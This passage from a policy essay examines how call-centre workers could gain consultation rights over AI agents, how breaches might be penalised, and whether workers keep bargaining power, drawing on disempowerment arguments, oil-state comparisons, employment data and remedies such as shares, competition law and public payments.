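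The invented law could therefore also forbid a bank to route domestic customers' calls to an AI agent whose developer had not consulted the people affected, even if the bank's contractor was abroad. *Call center e IA, il primo settore che l'algoritmo svuota* (Cavalli, 2026) reports that Spain has placed a duty on the companies that customers call, requiring them to provide a human operator. A developer could still refuse to enter the country. Call-centre workers would lose less from that than Canadian publishers lost when Meta dropped news, at least until foreign competitors with cheaper service took their employers' customers.

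*The product is general-purpose.* The developer may release a model that writes code, translates and answers questions, and leave a software firm to turn it into a call-centre agent. The developer could then say, perhaps truthfully, that it never intended the model for call centres. French employers can make a similar argument. In its comment on the Copilot case, CMS accepts that AI can be a new technology but denies that introducing it always triggers consultation.

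The law could bind whoever adapts the model and require the developer to supply the facts that only it has. It could also presume that a developer that advertises the model to call centres is targeting them, unless the developer proves otherwise. A further trigger might apply once a model handled 5 per cent of the sector's calls. This would be harder to evade but would come after release, so the council could negotiate only over further expansion.

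*No representative body exists.* Nobody can organise 200,000 people in 120 days. A developer allowed by law to choose whom to consult might pick a friendly staff association. The labour authority could instead draw a temporary council by lot from volunteers, give it professional advisers and hold an election within a year. This council could commission the tests and publish objections. But it couldn't call a strike, and the developer would have little reason to believe that workers would accept any deal the council made.

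A permanent council would be better, and the law could require employers to help set it up by supplying staff contact details. American employers already give these details to a union that shows enough support. The council would also need an online meeting place outside the employers' systems, because workers whose every call is recorded may not trust the company's chat software.

### What a breach should cost

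Suppose the developer has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion and would earn an extra €20 million in profit by launching the agent a month early. Suppose also that the authorities have an even chance of proving the breach and collecting the penalty.

| Penalty for one month's breach | Amount if collected | Developer's expected gain from the breach |
|---|---|---|
| €1,000 a day, as in the CS Group order | €30,000 | €19.985 million |
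| Fixed fine | €5 million | €17.5 million |
| The month's extra profit | €20 million | €10 million |
| Three times that profit | €60 million | −€10 million |
| 3 per cent of worldwide turnover | €300 million | −€130 million |

To make the breach unprofitable, a fixed fine would have to exceed €40 million, the profit divided by the chance of paying. Even that might be too little if being first to market wins customers who later find it expensive to switch. A fine set as a multiple of the profit adjusts to each product, but the court has to estimate the profit from records that the developer controls. Turnover is easier to verify, but a fine based on it may be so large that the authority hesitates to impose it or the developer appeals for years, which would lower the chance of payment assumed in the table.

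If a court suspends a launch before it happens, the developer earns nothing by rushing and has a reason to finish the consultation quickly. If the court acts a month later, the developer keeps the first month's profit, and employers may already have dismissed the staff who used to answer the calls. The council therefore needs a hearing within days. Suspension stops the breach and works well with a penalty set at a multiple of the profit, which removes what the developer earned before the court acted.

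Who receives the money also matters. In Kuttner's *Laws That Create Countervailing Power*, the organiser Steven Kest describes a San Francisco ordinance that requires landlords to bargain with tenants' associations. If a landlord refuses, tenants are entitled to a rent reduction, as they would be if the building had no hot water. A tenant therefore gains directly from enforcing the duty. The call-centre law could similarly divide part of the penalty among affected workers. The money shouldn't go to the council, which might then gain more from a breach than from an agreement.

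### Choosing and paying the representatives

The council's ten members might serve three-year terms, with some seats reserved for people at smaller employers so that workers at the largest call centres don't choose every member. A tenth of the workers, acting together, could demand a vote to remove a member. Workers would also vote on any agreement, which would stop members from trading away jobs at one group of employers to protect their own.

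Elections give staff representatives a reason to act and to make sure voters notice. At RATP, the Paris transport operator, a managers' union filed a formal complaint on 30 September 2026 that the company had not properly consulted staff representatives about AI. ActuIA's *IA à la RATP* (2026) notes that workplace elections were due from 19 to 23 October. The complaint may still be justified, but voters would need some facts to judge it. For the same reason, the call-centre council should publish its experts' findings when the agent goes on sale, leaving out only genuine trade secrets.

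Independence depends heavily on money, and every source has a drawback.

- *Donors* can steer an organisation. Andrias and Sachs cite research that a foundation, the Garland Fund, shifted the NAACP's priorities from racial violence and labour rights towards education.
- *Members' dues* make leaders answer to members, but people can benefit without paying, and low-paid workers can't give much.
- *Government money* depends on who governs. Kuttner recalls that Massachusetts Fair Share, a campaigning group, lost about half its paid organisers when President Reagan ended the volunteer programme that supported them.
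- *Company money* may make representatives reluctant to offend the company.

Andrias and Sachs favour mixed funding. They would accept some money from the opposing side if it covers only part of the budget and the company can't withdraw it at will. In the invented sector, employers and developers might jointly pay a compulsory levy of €1 a month per worker, which would raise €2.4 million a year. If one worker in ten also paid €2 a month in dues, the council would have another €480,000 a year. The labour authority would collect the levy but couldn't reduce it for disliking the council's position. In the United States, such a levy could be challenged as unconstitutional compelled speech.

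The law would also need to forbid developers from making private payments to council members or giving them jobs for a period after they leave office. Andrias and Sachs suggest that, in return for legal powers, organisations might have to govern themselves democratically, disclose their finances and represent everyone fairly. Those duties would protect call-centre workers who never join a union or pay dues.

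### Small firms and size thresholds

Critics of such duties argue that they burden small companies most. If the developer's lawyers and documents cost €200,000 on top of the €400,000 review, the total would be 0.006 per cent of a €10 billion turnover but 20 per cent of a €3 million one. The four-month wait may hurt a start-up even more. One that spends €500,000 a month before its first sale would need another €2 million to survive the wait, while an established rival went on selling the agent it had already released. Like high licence fees, the duty could therefore protect frontier developers from new competitors.

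Size thresholds are the usual way to spare small employers. France, for example, requires companies to consult a works council about new technology only if they have at least 50 employees. Suppose 200 of the 300 call-centre employers have 30 workers each, or 6,000 in total. Exempting these employers from separate consultations would spare two-thirds of employers but leave 97 per cent of workers covered. The sector council would represent the other 6,000 in talks with the developer. One joint review is also cheaper than many small ones. If all 300 employers each spent €10,000 on an expert, the total would be €3 million.

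Across a whole economy, exempting small employers would leave out many more people. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an October survey that found 42 per cent of the EU's small and medium-sized businesses and somewhat larger "mid-caps" already used AI or algorithmic management. Basic rights, such as an explanation of a score or a review by a human, cost less than a full consultation and could apply to employers of any size.

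The number of employees is a poor threshold for developers, because a company with 40 staff could sell software that does the work of thousands. The law could instead exempt a developer with low turnover whose agent handles less than 1 per cent of the sector's calls. Some companies would stop just below the line, as Californian insurers did when they asked for increases of 6.9 per cent. A large developer might also sell through dozens of small resellers. To prevent this, the authority could count all agents built on the same model together and charge the model's developer for the review once the total passed 1 per cent. A start-up that built its agent on a frontier developer's model would then not have to pay for the review.

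## Whether the rights survive if AI replaces the people who hold them

In the invented call-centre example, an AI agent could do the work of 40,000 people in a sector of 200,000. If the other 160,000 went on strike, banks and phone companies would still have trouble answering their customers. If a later version could do all the work, a strike would do employers almost no harm, and the workers' council would have only its legal powers left. Some researchers think this could happen across the whole economy, and that the legal powers might not last either.

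### The argument from lost leverage

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy and the state even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, concentrate on what companies and governments gain by looking after people. Together, their arguments run roughly as follows:

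1. Companies and governments meet people's demands largely because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
2. AI may become able to do most of this work better or more cheaply, and companies and countries that hold back from using it will lose to those that don't.
3. People whom nobody needs can't put pressure on anyone by withholding their work or money.
4. The law won't make up for this, because AI companies can use their growing wealth to change it, and a government that lives on taxes from those companies has little reason to resist.
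5. People will therefore lose their bargaining power and, eventually, the rights that depended on it.

History gives the first premise some support. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated armies. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order. *The Intelligence Curse* adds an older example. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could fight with it. Once smiths could work iron, states could arm many ordinary men, and economic inequality fell.

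The second premise is a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. That assumption could be wrong if companies ran short of customers, or if voters blocked data centres, before AI had made most workers unnecessary.

Workers could also lose leverage before AI can do their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to stop training people for work they plan to automate, and students to avoid those occupations. The resulting shortage of skilled people would give companies another reason to automate.

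### States that live on oil

The claim about governments relies on a comparison with countries that depend on oil revenue. A government that taxes wages has a financial reason to build schools, but one that sells oil does not need a productive population. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, company taxes provided on average 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's government revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine expect taxes on AI companies to raise the share of revenue that other countries get from company taxes towards those levels.

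Oil wealth doesn't determine how a government behaves, though. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had long-serving autocrats, and both had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109 in 2010. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, argue that threats of revolt gave rulers such as Oman's a reason to pay for public services. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a government with AI surveillance and armed drones.

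Ross (2013) concludes in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* that oil's most reliable political effect is to help autocracies survive. Studies disagree about its effect on democracies. Some find that oil makes them more stable, some find no such effect, and some find that it can help bring them down in poorer countries. This weakens the comparison for the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based.

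Even the finding about autocracies is disputed. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2008) found no link between dependence on oil and minerals and weaker democracy. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed data going back to 1800 from the later version of that study. It found that countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but that after 1980 those without oil did so at more than twice the rate. Andersen and Ross argue that this is because foreign companies took most of the oil profit until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry and began to collect it themselves.

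The comparison between oil and AI could be wrong in either direction. Oil states still need soldiers and officials, and their oil will run out, so a state with very capable AI might depend on its people even less than an oil state does. But an AI developer can lose customers within months to a rival with a better model, while an oil field keeps its value when a neighbour discovers another one. Competition may therefore keep AI profits, and the taxes on them, well below what the comparison suggests.

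### A strike at three levels of automation

In the bargaining formula, a strike works by lowering the company's fallback. In an invented example, a company's staff could earn €20 million a year elsewhere, and the two sides have equal bargaining strength. The other numbers in the example change as AI improves.

| What AI can do | Joint value if staff work | Company's earnings during a strike | Staff get | Company gets |
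|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very little alone | €100 million | €10 million | €55 million | €45 million |
| About half the work | €130 million | €60 million | €45 million | €85 million |
| Nearly all the work | €150 million | €140 million | €20 million, elsewhere | €140 million |

In the second row, the staff produce more than before but earn less, because the company now loses less from a strike. If the same AI had raised the joint value to €160 million, they would instead get €60 million. Their pay depends on how much they add to what the AI can do alone, so a union has a reason to bargain over the kind of AI a company buys as well as the staff's share of the gains.

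In the third row, the staff would add €10 million to the company's earnings but could earn €20 million elsewhere, so there is no deal to make and they leave. If AI also reduced what they could earn elsewhere to €4 million, they would keep their jobs but earn €7 million, about an eighth of what they earned at the start.

### Jobs and pay so far

American payroll data don't show an economy close to the third row. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no evidence of widespread job displacement in records from the payroll company ADP, which cover millions of workers up to June 2026. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. This gap had widened steadily over the previous year, and there was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

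The 19 per cent is a gap between two groups of young people, not the share of the exposed group who were dismissed. Companies can produce this gap by hiring fewer graduates. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November that year, so any decline before then must have had another cause.

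There is less evidence on pay. Business Data Solutions' *Brynjolfsson, Chandar & Chen — Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), a summary of an earlier version of the ADP study, reports that employers adjusted mainly through employment rather than wages. Freelancers are an exception because they lost earnings as well as work.

Some findings suggest the opposite. Marciniak cites research by Babina and colleagues finding that American firms that invested more in AI increased their sales and employment faster, although the gains went mostly to larger firms. He also describes an experiment with 453 professionals in which ChatGPT cut the time spent on writing tasks by 40 per cent and raised the quality of the work by 18 per cent, with the weaker writers gaining most.

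That last result is good for the weaker writers but less so for the stronger ones, who become easier to replace. Prewitt expects this to be AI's main effect on bargaining. He thinks AI won't replace people but could make their contributions more interchangeable, as factories did in the early industrial revolution. Stiefenhofer (2025) goes much further in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, arguing that AI workers that cost almost nothing to run would eventually push wages towards zero. His argument concerns systems that can replace people generally, so it can't be tested against today's payroll data.

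For now, experienced workers can still bargain. The young people who weren't hired have lost the most, and they can't strike. If companies keep hiring fewer young people, unions in these occupations will have fewer members in ten years, even if no current member loses a job.

### Courts can protect people whom nobody needs

Courts can enforce workers' rights regardless of how much a company needs its staff. French judges suspended AI systems because employers had failed to consult works councils, and the staff didn't have to show that they were hard to replace. Pensioners also have enforceable rights, although most of them no longer work.

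Suppose the law forbids the company in the third row to use its AI without the staff's consent, and that it would earn only €60 million without the AI. The staff could agree to leave in return for payment. The company would then earn €140 million from the AI and the staff €20 million elsewhere, or €160 million in all. Without a deal they would get €80 million between them, so the deal gives them another €80 million to divide. If they split it equally, the staff end up with €60 million, including €40 million a year from a company that no longer needs them.

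The weakness is that somebody must enforce the order. If the company sees only a one-in-four chance of enforcement, the payment falls to €10 million. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons enforcement might decline. A government that relies on AI companies for revenue has more to lose by offending them, and one with automated police has less to fear from protest. The example of pensioners is also weaker than it looks, because working people have a reason to defend pensions they expect to receive themselves. If few people worked, nobody with economic leverage would have the same reason to defend the rights of those without it.

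### Rights won now may last

Rights and organisations that exist before AI replaces many workers might survive, as some democracies have survived the discovery of oil. Norway was a stable democracy with little corruption when it discovered oil, and its citizens have shared in the wealth. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that relatively strong democracies avoided this harm. Drago and Laine accept that institutions have a lot of inertia, though they expect incentives to matter more in the long run.

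A legislature can repeal a right, however, and in the example the company would gain €40 million a year from repeal. A right can also lose its force while the statute remains. The National Labor Relations Act is still in effect, but few private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union. Competition between countries adds to the pressure to weaken these rights, because a government may fear that costly protections will drive investment abroad. A constitutional guarantee or an international agreement would be harder to undo than a statute, but it would also be more difficult to secure.

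### People as customers, voters, sources of data and hosts

AI companies may need people for other things after they stop needing their labour, but not everyone has these to the same degree.

*Customers.* Consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the American economy, according to Kulveit and colleagues, so companies as a whole can't easily do without customers. But a single company can dismiss its staff and lose few sales. A company that saves €10 million in wages loses €100,000 in sales if its former staff used to spend 1 per cent of those wages on its products. Most consumers get their money from work, so their power as customers would fall along with their wages. Drago and Laine think much of the economy could eventually consist of companies and wealthy owners trading with one another.

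*Voters.* People who lose their jobs keep their full vote, which makes voting the most evenly distributed source of leverage. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that elections could continue while politicians increasingly rely on AI to draft laws and advise them on policy, leaving voters with less influence over those laws and policies.

*Sources of data.* Prewitt argues that the data companies have collected so far is a small part of what they will want, which could include continuous measurements of blood chemistry or signals from brain implants. People might then bargain before they let anyone collect this new data. A hospital system with millions of patients would have much more to offer than a novelist whose books a developer has already copied. However, developers may find substitutes for some of the new data.

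Places that host data centres keep some leverage however capable AI becomes, because data centres will still need land, electricity and permits. Marciniak reports that data centres used 22 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and the Irish regulator now requires new ones to provide generation or storage to match their maximum demand. After the Chilean court's ruling on the Cerrillos data centre, Google withdrew its original design and announced that a new one would use air cooling. But much of this leverage belongs to landowners and permit authorities, so a tenant who lives beside a data centre benefits only if the authority bargains on her behalf.

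### Turning leverage into ownership

Workers who expect to lose their leverage could use it now to obtain a lasting asset, such as shares. In the example, staff with a veto could ask for shares that would earn €40 million a year, about 29 per cent of the company's profit, instead of an annual payment that stops if the law changes. The property laws protecting ordinary shares would have powerful defenders, because wealthy investors rely on them too.

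The price of the veto depends on when both sides expect the legislature to repeal it. If they expect repeal in five years, the veto is worth at most five payments of €40 million, or €200 million. If they expect repeal next year, it is worth €40 million. Staff who have to buy shares out of their wages have a harder problem. Those in the second row of the table get €45 million a year and would lose €25 million of that by the third row. At a return of 5 per cent, they would need €500 million to replace the loss, which is more than eleven years' pay.

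*The Intelligence Curse* also makes ownership central in the longer term, after a period in which tools that help people work, rather than replace them, keep people economically useful. Drago and Laine thought in April 2025 that people would keep an advantage in vague tasks that depend on context for at least a few years. They relied partly on measurements by METR, a research group, showing that the length of software tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put the more recent figure at about four months, so people may have less time to bargain than Drago and Laine expected.

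A claim on profits also needs an owner who can enforce it. According to Drago and Laine, OpenAI's original structure would have distributed profits above a certain level to the world, but in 2025 the company was changing it to remove the limits on what it could keep. The world had no shares and no representative in the negotiations. Even people with shares may have no say over what the company does. People who never had any leverage, such as graduates looking for a first job, would have nothing to exchange for shares.

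### Competition law, public ownership and payments to the public

Most of these difficulties would affect other remedies for concentrated power too, because each needs a state that is willing to act.

| Remedy | What it needs from the state | How it works with rights |
|---|---|---|
| Rights to information, consultation and bargaining | Courts that enforce them, and protection for organisers | |
| Competition law and utility-style regulation | Regulators able to set and police rules for chips, clouds and models | Customers gain alternatives; workers still need a way to claim a share |
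| Public ownership | Money, technical skill and honest management | Staff and users can report and challenge abuses by the public owner |
| Taxes or shares paid to the public | Power to tax mobile companies, and a promise to keep paying | Payments reach people who can't bargain; organisations can defend them |

The best case for competition rules is that they reach parts of the industry that works councils don't. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports that Nvidia had between 80 and 95 per cent of the market for graphics chips used in AI, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated cloud computing. Antitrust lawsuits can take years and deal with one company's conduct at a time, so the article recommends setting rules in advance. For example, a cloud company might have to serve rival developers on equal terms or give up owning a developer. With more choice,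 customers could get better terms without having to organise.

Competition does much less for workers whom AI can replace. Five developers would offer employers cheaper AI than one would, and employers competing with each other would adopt it sooner. Competition rules could therefore limit a developer's power over its customers, but the argument that workers lose leverage when AI can replace them would still apply.

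Public ownership could give everyone a share of the profits and guarantee basic access to AI. Norway's oil fund, which Drago and Laine value at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, shows what is possible. But Andersen and Ross found that oil began to hold back democracy only after governments took control of the profits, which is a warning to less democratic countries. Prewitt fears that a state that controlled the leading AI would itself become unaccountable. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* proposes narrower public options that would compete with private companies, such as publicly provided computing, as well as cooperatives owned by their users. Either would leave the government with less power.

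Unlike the rights in the table, taxing AI profits and paying the proceeds to the public would benefit people even if they have no job, contract or organisation. It would help the graduate whom a union contract leaves out. It could also strengthen workers who still bargain, because with another income they can hold out longer.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest progressive taxes on AI revenue but see a danger in relying on them. Citizens living on government payments would depend on a government that no longer depended on taxing them. In an Indonesian experiment that Ross describes, people monitored officials more closely when the researcher's treatment involved taxation, but not when it involved a windfall, which suggests one way this could weaken democracy. Giving people individually owned shares would make them less dependent on the government, because a government that wanted to cut their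 income would have to confiscate the shares instead of lowering next year's payment.

Rights raise little money for people outside the bargain and don't create a rival to Nvidia, so they can't replace taxes and public ownership. But it isn't safe to rely on taxes and public ownership alone, because a government could cut the payments or let a public AI company spy on its users. Somebody would then have to find out, object and make the government lose political support. Unions, consumer associations and data intermediaries could do that, and they are easier to build while their members still have something to withhold.
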